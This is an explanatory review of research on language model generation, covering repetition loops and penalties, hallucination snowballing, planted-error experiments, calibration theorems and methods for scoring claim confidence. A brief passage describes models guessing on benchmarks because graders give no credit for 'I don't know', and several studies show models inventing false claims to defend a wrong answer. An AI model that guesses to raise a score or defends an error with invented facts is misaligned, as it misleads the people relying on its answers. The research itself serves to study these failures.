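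A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed maximum, the repeating token's score advantage can grow larger than the penalty. For example, subtracting 1 from the token's score raises the probability at which nucleus sampling locks onto it from .9 to .961, which a loop can soon exceed. Chen and Wang calculated how many of 150 repeated passages would still be locked at the end of their test, with ranges covering the eleven post-trained models.

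| Sampling method | Passages still locked |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0% |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.9 | 71–100% |
| The same, with a fixed penalty for any token already used | 19–100% |
| The same, with a penalty for each use in the last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| The same, with a penalty for each use in the whole text | 0% |
| The same, with DRY | 0–2% |

DRY is a repetition penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated stretch. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it can miss repetition in structured text such as lists and data records. When one of these marks came after every six tokens, 61 per cent of passages locked in repetition stayed locked, compared with 0.2 per cent when it came after every eight.

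Chen and Wang also penalised the number of times a continuation has recurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0. But penalties also suppress useful repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. Using only Chen and Wang's penalty restored the accuracy and left one loop that ran to the limit.

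A model can repeat itself for a long time even without a lock. If each token in a 20-token loop has a probability of .999, plain sampling produces about 50 more copies on average before it escapes. In Chen and Wang's tests, plain sampling from Qwen3-4B produced loops that ran to the 3,000-token limit in 24 of 360 structured texts, while Llama-3.1-8B produced none.

### What would identify the main cause

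The three explanations may describe parts of the same process. The training data contains repetition, so minimizing log loss teaches the model to copy, and induction heads do the copying. Vera Zúñiga cites research in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data determined whether induction heads formed.

To separate the effects of training data, network design and training objective, researchers would have to vary all three in one experiment. They could train several network designs on matched data with and without repeated phrases, using log loss for some models and unlikelihood training for others. Using the same prompts and decoding methods for every model, they would count how often each one enters a loop and how long it stays there. If removing the repeated phrases ended the loops under every design and objective, the data would be the main cause. Large differences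 between designs trained on the same data with the same objective would suggest that network design contributes to the loops.

An easier test would check calibration inside loops. For each number of repeats, researchers could compare the model's probability of another repeat with how often real texts in its training data continue repeating at that point. If the two match, the data explains the model's growing confidence. If the model's probability is higher, the excess must come from the objective or the network. The tenfold amplification that Li and colleagues found can't distinguish these explanations, because greedy decoding would overproduce likely tokens even if the model matched its training data exactly.

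## Does one false statement lead to more?

False statements may reinforce one another, much as each copy of a sentence in a repetitive loop makes another copy more probable. For example, a model that has written a wrong date might then invent an event that fits it. Experimental results conflict on how often this happens, and most come from post-trained models.

### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) coined the term "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, both post-trained models, with greedy decoding on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Within each set, every question had the same correct answer, and a model could justify the wrong answer only by making a false claim.

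| Question | Right answer | Claim needed to defend the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (All were primes between 1,000 and 20,000) | Yes | A factor of the number |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | A senator who did both |
| Given these 12 flights among 14 cities, can one fly from this city to that one? | No | A flight that is not on the list |

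ChatGPT answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17 per cent. Both nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. GPT-4 wrote, for instance, that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers asked about the false claims in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own as wrong and GPT-4 87 per cent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because every claim in this second test was false, so any tendency to answer "no" would have raised the scores. Still, both models made many false claims that they could identify as false when asked about them separately.

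Zhang and colleagues explain that a transformer does too little computation before its first word to work out whether a large number is prime. If that word is a wrong "no", even a model that predicts human text very accurately would usually go on to give a false factor, because people who write that a number isn't prime tend to name a factor next. So this kind of snowballing doesn't require poor next-token calibration.

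Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its explanation contained a snowballed claim about 95 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that one error can cause another, but the questions were chosen to make this happen, so it can't show how common snowballing is in ordinary prose.

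### Errors planted in earlier answers

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors also lead to more errors when the task doesn't force them to. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

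The main tests used post-trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of its runs even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns. With a constant error rate, as in LeCun's formula, of 1 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

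The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier wrong total does not by itself explain the fall. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, they wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

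When all the earlier answers were right, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in those answers, even in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

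Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Asking other models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it, which supports the idea that the wrong answers themselves lower later accuracy.

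An error can also make every later answer wrong without making the model worse at its task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of its numbers, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each record fixed the problem within two steps. The model made no new errors by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because it correctly added one each time, but a fact-checker would mark every later number as false.

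The same model also had to recognise codes it had seen earlier in the ledger. Its error rate on this task rose from 0.2 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of the two computers. Accuracy can therefore fall as a text goes on even if errors don't cause one another.

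Planted errors do more damage when a model can copy them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models a question, inserted a wrong answer as if it were the model's earlier reply, and asked the same question again. On problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37 per cent. In three small models, accuracy fell by 10 to 42 per cent after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62 per cent after five copies of it.

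Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. On hard science questions with four options, 70 per cent of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers matched the planted one after two copies of it, and 99 per cent did after ten. Models that had done well on a question beforehand were not much better at resisting the planted answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so reasoning first does not always protect a model.

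*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned agents (models that act by calling other programs) often repeated a call that had just failed. After a call had failed twice, another attempt at it was about 28 times as likely as after one failure (a difference of 3.33 nats). An error message that quoted the failed call roughly doubled the likelihood of repetition, because it put another copy of the call in the prefix. This is the same self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues found in repeated sentences.

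### Why longer answers are less accurate

The evidence for snowballing is much weaker in ordinary factual prose. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a post-trained model, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into short factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google. The share of claims that these sources supported, called factual precision, fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at about 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

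To find out whether early errors caused the decline, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
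| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false sentence had almost no effect on the rest of the text. This is good evidence because the researchers introduced the error themselves, but the test was mild. Little in an actor's biography depends on his exact birthday, and most claims in the falsified sentences were still true. An error about his profession might have had a larger effect.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for runs of errors in unaltered biographies. They labelled each claim 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, then measured the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each label and the label a fixed number of claims later. If one error led to many others, the correlation would stay positive over several claims. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances.

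This effect is not negligible, although the researchers call it weak. If 9 per cent of claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 18 per cent of the time after a false one and 8 per cent of the time after a true one. The effect fades quickly, so each false claim leads to only about 0.11 further false claims on average. Some of these may be single mistakes counted twice, since one wrong name can make two neighbouring claims false.

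Length alone did not explain the decline either. The researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then write 200 words about their career. When the first part grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the second part fell only from 92.5 to 92.3 per cent.

Their own explanation is facts exhaustion. A model can fill a short biography with the facts it recalls most reliably, but a longer one requires more obscure details, which it is more likely to get wrong. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher for texts on two topics. For early life and career, precision was 88.3 per cent instead of 86.0. The total length was the same, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic. This fits the explanation well, although the researchers could not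 directly observe which facts GPT-4o had learned.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, draws the opposite conclusion after studying long factual answers from post-trained Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models with reasoning turned off. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The correlation in Zhao and colleagues' biographies implies a larger ratio, about 2.2, so the two studies differ more in how they interpret the clustering than in how much they find.

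Errors could cluster because a model has learned less about some parts of a subject than others. To test whether one false claim leads to more, Chakrabarti used a larger model's probabilities to suppress tokens on which it and the smaller model disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent. But the larger model may have steered the text towards facts it had learned, so the test does not show that one false claim caused the next.

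Chakrabarti also concludes that larger models deteriorate faster within an answer, but this conclusion depends heavily on measuring deterioration as a percentage of the initial error rate. In biographies, Qwen3-0.6B started with 97 per cent of its claims unsupported, so it could hardly get worse, whereas Qwen3-32B started at 14 per cent. On a broader set of topics, the error rate rose over an answer by roughly 9 percentage points in the smallest model, 23 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 in the 32-billion one, so the rise in percentage points did not increase steadily with model size.

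Runs of errors can be misleading in other data too. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families five related questions in a single prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent on the first question to 30.1 per cent on the fifth. It also fell from 45 to 24 per cent after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30 to 57 per cent after four right ones. The researchers interpret these streaks as momentum, with errors causing more errors.

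But half of the topics were popular and half obscure, and that alone could produce such streaks. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly on popular topics and 20 per cent on obscure ones, and its errors within each topic are independent. Its overall accuracy is 40 per cent. After three wrong answers the topic is probably obscure, so the expected accuracy on the next question falls to 24 per cent, even though no error influenced another. Also, only the fourth and fifth questions can follow three errors in a row, and accuracy was lower on those questions anyway.

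Fiction offers another check, because a story can contradict itself even if it makes no claims about the world. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that in long stories by post-trained models, the number of inconsistencies grew roughly in proportion to length. If each inconsistency led to several more, the number should have grown faster than length.

### What makes an error spread

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether a later statement depends on an earlier one. In the prime-number questions, any explanation of a wrong answer has to be false. In the ledger, each number depends on the one before it. But an actor's list of films does not depend on his birthday, so the list can be correct even if the birthday is false.

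Long procedures show the effect of dependence on a larger scale. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on tasks such as tracing a route through many cities, where each step depends on earlier ones. Most of the models were instruction-tuned, and some were reasoning models. They made more mistakes later in their output. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 29.7 for outputs of about 500 tokens to 5.3 for outputs of about 8,000. But some tasks gave credit only for a flawless output, so scores would have fallen with length even at a constant error rate.

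Errors can spread without such dependence if they form a visible pattern. In the running-sum task, the model could still add the next number correctly to a wrong total, but a long list of wrong totals made another wrong total more likely. One false birthday in a fluent biography does not form such a pattern. The effect of a pattern may also explain why repeated mistakes did more harm than single ones in the experiments by Nam and colleagues.

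A model that can reason before it answers may correct an error, even when later steps depend on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, and had the model continue from that step. The model reached the right answer without addressing the error in 45.3 per cent of cases, corrected the error in 26.9 per cent, and got the answer wrong in 27.8 per cent. These figures come from a judging model. The share of wrong answers was 43.0 per cent under a simpler set of rules, so the true rate is uncertain.

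Recovery also depends on the error and the text before it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models recovered more often from large numerical errors than from small ones, and more often when the preceding text contained evidence for the right value. A model asked whether a number is prime has such evidence if it tried several divisions before answering, but not if it started with "no".

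Models may correct planted errors more easily than their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning. The skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes, and even when a model identified one, it often repeated it. This makes sense, because a model usually assigns high probability to the mistakes it makes.

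### Evidence from base models

Few researchers have run such tests on base models. The most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), in which researchers at the company Essential AI planted errors in reasoning about mathematics, code, logic and trivia, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They used 40 versions of the OLMo-2 base models, saved at different points in pre-training. After "Wait," one early version continued, "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

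In 231 of 240 combinations of model version and question set, the model overcame at least one planted error. Overcoming one error is a weak test, but accuracy also rose with the amount of pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used. Next-token training alone can therefore teach a model to recover from errors. However, the models recovered far more often when "Wait," was inserted, and nothing inserts it when a base model writes an essay.

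They had more trouble with their own errors, and overcame at least one in only 154 of the 240 combinations. This is partly because, for this test, the researchers kept only questions that every version of a given size had got wrong, which were bound to be hard.

The results for program code are much worse. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested small code models that had not been trained on human preferences. They gave each model the beginning of a correct program, or the same beginning with one operator reversed, such as a minus in place of a plus. CodeGen-2B successfully completed 54.9 per cent of the programs from the correct beginning and 3.1 per cent from the faulty one. With no beginning, it succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time.

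The faulty line stayed in the program, so the model had to write code that made up for it. This was often possible, but the model rarely managed it. The result was similar for real bugs from programmers' rejected submissions, where success fell from 37.8 to 4.3 per cent. These models are old and small, and code is a severe test because one wrong operator can break a whole program.

The training data may determine how well a base model recovers from a false statement. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pre-trained models on artificial mathematics problems whose solutions contained mistakes followed immediately by corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Most published prose contains few such corrections because writers fix their mistakes before publishing. A base model may therefore have learned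 much more about continuing from a false sentence than about retracting it.

Base models are probably prone to snowballing after a wrong answer, because snowballing follows from predicting text that fits the prefix. If Sinha and colleagues are right that self-conditioning comes from predicting likely continuations, it is probably at least as strong in base models as in the post-trained models they tested. It is less clear whether Zhao and colleagues' reassuring result carries over, because they used greedy decoding. Plain sampling from a base model sometimes picks unlikely tokens, which can introduce false details that greedy decoding would have avoided.

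## What a model's probabilities say about the truth of a generated claim

A base model's next-token probabilities tend to be accurate, but they may not show readers which generated claims to doubt. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and a string can be much less or much more probable than the claim it expresses.

A claim's probability is split among its paraphrases. Suppose we ask a model when a bridge opened. It gives the correct year, 1932, in 80 per cent of its answers, spread evenly over 40 phrasings, and a wrong year, 1923, in the other 20 per cent, spread evenly over two. Each correct string has a probability of .02 and each wrong one .10. The two most probable strings are therefore false, although the correct claim is four times as probable as the wrong one. To get the probability of a claim, we have to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it.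 There are usually too many to list, but we can estimate the total by sampling answers and counting the share that make the claim.

A string's probability also shrinks with its length. If every token has a probability of .9, a 10-token sentence has a probability of .35 and a 40-token sentence .015, even if both make the same claim. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a 20-token sentence contains a date with a probability of .1 and the other 19 tokens have .99 each, the geometric mean is .88.

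Each token's probability depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a model gives Lyon a 5 per cent chance of being a chemist's birthplace and happens to sample it. It may then give France a 98 per cent chance of being the country where she grew up. If it would have named France only 1 per cent of the time after any other birthplace, the claim that she grew up in France had a probability of about 6 per cent before the model wrote "Lyon". Snowballing works the same way, since a false factor is a likely continuation once a model has denied that a prime number is prime. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the extreme example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No continuation of it is true, but some are much more probable than others.

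### Errors that remain under perfect calibration

Even if we knew the probability of every claim, and these probabilities were perfectly calibrated, 40 per cent of the claims that the model generates with a probability of 60 per cent would be false. A single sample doesn't show which claims had that probability, because "The bridge opened in 1932" reads the same whether its probability was 60 or 99 per cent.

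Even a small chance of error in each claim adds up over a long text. If an essay makes 50 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, it contains 2.5 false claims on average, and all 50 are true only 8 per cent of the time. For an even chance that the whole essay is true, each claim would need a 98.6 per cent chance of being true. If errors cluster in some essays, more essays are free of errors, but the average is still 2.5 false claims per essay.

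Calibration describes groups of claims, and *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) notes that no method can guarantee it for a single input. Suppose nine tenths of a model's claims are about famous people and are true 99 per cent of the time, while the rest are about obscure people and are true 59 per cent of the time. A confidence of 95 per cent for every claim is then calibrated overall, but far too high for claims about obscure people. The paper therefore uses multicalibration, which aims for calibration within many overlapping groups.

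### Facts that occur once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model has to make errors about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and states at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt.

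Suppose the training data consists of birthday notices, and 20 per cent of them are singletons, meaning that they state a fact that appears in no other notice. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of new notices will state a birthday that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model must assign at least about that much probability to statements absent from the data. Nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. The model may still reproduce every singleton correctly, as their number only indicates how many facts are missing.

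In general, with high probability,

share of false statements ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber facts. A model that only repeated its training data would make no errors, but it would never state the missing 20 per cent of birthdays, so its miscalibration would be at least 20 points, which reduces the bound to zero. The bound is close to the best possible. A program that repeats known facts 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20 per cent of its statements are false.

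Calibration here means that a model states things about as often as people write them. The facts that a model states in one of every million documents should also appear, on average, in one of every million human documents. Semantic calibration concerns a model's answers to a particular question. A model may give Einstein's birthday nearly every time someone asks for it, but state it in only one of a million unprompted documents. The second figure is low because the subject seldom comes up, not because the model is uncertain.

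Token calibration is yet another property. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are calibrated on tokens but seldom produce plausible falsehoods, because they mostly write gibberish. They also reject the idea that writing one token at a time explains such falsehoods, since the chain rule allows any distribution over texts to be generated that way. Their theorem does not involve exposure bias or compounding errors.

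Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They use the language model as a classifier, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half of the test statements are true and half are random errors. Apart from small terms, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the classifier's error rate. In the birthday example, the classifier might reject the 20 per cent of true statements that are missing from the training data. It would then misclassify 10 per cent of all the test statements, so the lower bound on the model's error rate when it generates text would again be about 20 per cent.

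"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts a term that is larger for smaller training sets. With no miscalibration, it is about 19 per cent for a billion training examples and about 8 per cent for a million. For the capitals of countries, which appear many times, the bound falls to zero, so it doesn't require errors or rule them out. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

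### Objections to the theorem

Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable for base models, but not for chat assistants, which can decline to answer. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. It would not be calibrated, because it would leave out many facts that people write about.

But giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, nearly everything a model writes that is not in its training data is false, so it can avoid error entirely only by writing nothing new. If unseen statements outnumber facts by 1,000 to one, then with at least 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of the model's new statements are false.

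That conclusion is strong because its assumptions are strict. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out inferring one fact from another. But someone who reads that a man had lunch at a certain restaurant on Tuesday can infer that he has eaten there at least once. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this problem and say their theorem gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. They also concede that documents with several facts might lead to fewer errors than their bound predicts.

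It is also hard to check whether a model is calibrated in their sense, because this requires adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings of each fact. The 2025 version needs only a weaker property, calibration at a single probability threshold. An auditor could test this by comparing how often the model gives real and generated texts a probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues expect base models to pass, but the GPT-4 charts they cite as evidence cover only one-token answers.

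Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, to train simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

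They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training made the model less calibrated and cut false statements by about 40 per cent. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current language models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. Miscalibration lowers the theorem's minimum error rate but does not ensure that a model makes fewer errors.

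The theorem does not explain every kind of invented fact. Models are known for making up references to books and articles, yet most publications appear on many web pages, which means few are singletons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that survive post-training to the way developers grade models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although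 it made nearly four times as many errors. The paper proposes stating a penalty for errors in each question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right.

### Measuring confidence in one claim

Of the several ways to estimate how far to trust a claim in a long text, using the probabilities of its tokens takes the least compute. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording was given the preceding text. A low probability for a name or date is a useful warning, although it may only mean that the model could have phrased the claim differently. A high probability is less informative, especially after post-training. In Huang and colleagues' study, post-training raised the share of errors among high-probability answers. Müller and colleagues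 found that instruction tuning tends to push token probabilities towards the extremes.

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of paraphrase by grouping sampled answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups' shares. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0 bits. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, it is 0.92 bits. If those two agree with each other, it is 0.72 bits. Semantic confidence is 0.8 in both of the last two cases, because it is the share of answers in the largest group. An entropy of 0.92 bits does not indicate how often such answers are right, so it needs calibration before a reader can use it as a probability.

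*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to measure agreement between long texts. The simplest method extracts each claim from a text, generates other texts from the same prompt, and estimates how strongly each of those texts supports the claim. It did at least as well as the more complex methods. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, which often contain several claims. As with the biographies that give no birthplace, a claim's score depends on whether texts that don't mention the claim count against it.

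Agreement between samples does not show that a claim is true if the model makes the same error each time. If a wrong answer has a probability of 95 per cent, all ten of ten samples will give that answer about 60 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, so at least half of the answers agreed, but the correct answer is 1. They attribute the error to the model's input, which consists of tokens instead of letters, and taking more samples would not change that input.

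The 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues shows how common repeated errors are. Four post-trained reasoning models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the error rates calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Correct without check | Wrong without check | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
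|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. But about 13 per cent of the answers that passed it were still wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, and 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had judged its two answers consistent in these cases, so it probably made most of these errors twice.

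A third approach is to ask the model about the claim in a new session, where the rest of the text can't influence the answer. This helps most when an earlier error made the claim likely. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues generate a question for each claim, sample several answers, and compute their semantic entropy. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) combine such questioning with agreement between samples and report better results than earlier methods on two sets of long texts. However, when Bouchard and colleagues compared methods, checking claims against other sampled texts did at least as well as asking new questions.

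Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it was guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. But repeating the question won't reveal an error that the model makes regardless of context, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

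Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works less well. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures how well models estimate their own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent, when none answered more than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. They add that a low calibration error would not prove that a model is reliable, because a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence has no calibration error.

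Claim-level calibration converts any of these scores into the share of claims with that score that are true. Researchers estimate this share by checking many claims against reliable sources, and they report it as the confidence. If 85 per cent of the claims that appear in every sample are true, a new claim that appears in every sample gets a confidence of 85 per cent. This adjusts the average confidence for errors that the model repeats across samples, but it doesn't show which claims are wrong.

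The benefit also depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Suppose that in the essay with 50 claims, 40 have a 99 per cent chance of being true and ten have a 79 per cent chance, so the average is still 95 per cent. Deleting the ten doubtful claims reduces the expected number of false claims from 2.5 to 0.4 and raises the chance that the essay is entirely true from 6 to 67 per cent, but it also removes about eight true claims. If every claim had a score of 95 per cent, the scores would be just as well calibrated but would not help in choosing which claims to delete. Bouchard and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence claims was highly effective in practice.

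This kind of calibration requires examples of both true and false claims. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that a program can't learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can if experts also supply labelled errors. The labelled claims should also resemble the ones a reader cares about, because a score calibrated on actors' biographies may be badly wrong for chemistry. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains the model itself to judge each claim. It keeps this training separate from training for accuracy because the two interfered with each other when combined.

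### What a reader may infer

Suppose a generated biography states that an engineer was born in Seattle, and a reader has all four measurements.

| Measurement | Result | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Seattle" | .98 | The word fits the preceding text |
| Other sampled biographies that name Seattle | 9 of 10 | The claim is not a chance result of one sample |
| Answers to a separate question that name Seattle | 5 of 10 | The claim depends heavily on the rest of the biography |
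| Calibrated confidence | .6 | About 60 of 100 similar claims are true |

These results are compatible. If most of the biographies first mention a career at Boeing, a company long associated with Seattle, those biographies may all name the city as his birthplace. A question about the birthplace alone does not mention Boeing, so the answers vary more. The answers to the separate question deserve more weight than the first two measurements, and the calibrated confidence deserves even more if the claims used for calibration were also about little-known engineers.

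Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is stronger evidence than agreement. If ten answers about a person's birthplace name four different cities, at least three of those cities are wrong, however well calibrated the model is. If all ten name Seattle, the model would probably name it again, but the samples alone can't establish whether Seattle is right. For a base model that gives short answers to familiar kinds of question, Nakkiran and colleagues' results justify treating the level of agreement as a rough probability. For a post-trained model or a claim in the middle of an essay, a reader has to know how often similar claims have proved true or look up the fact.
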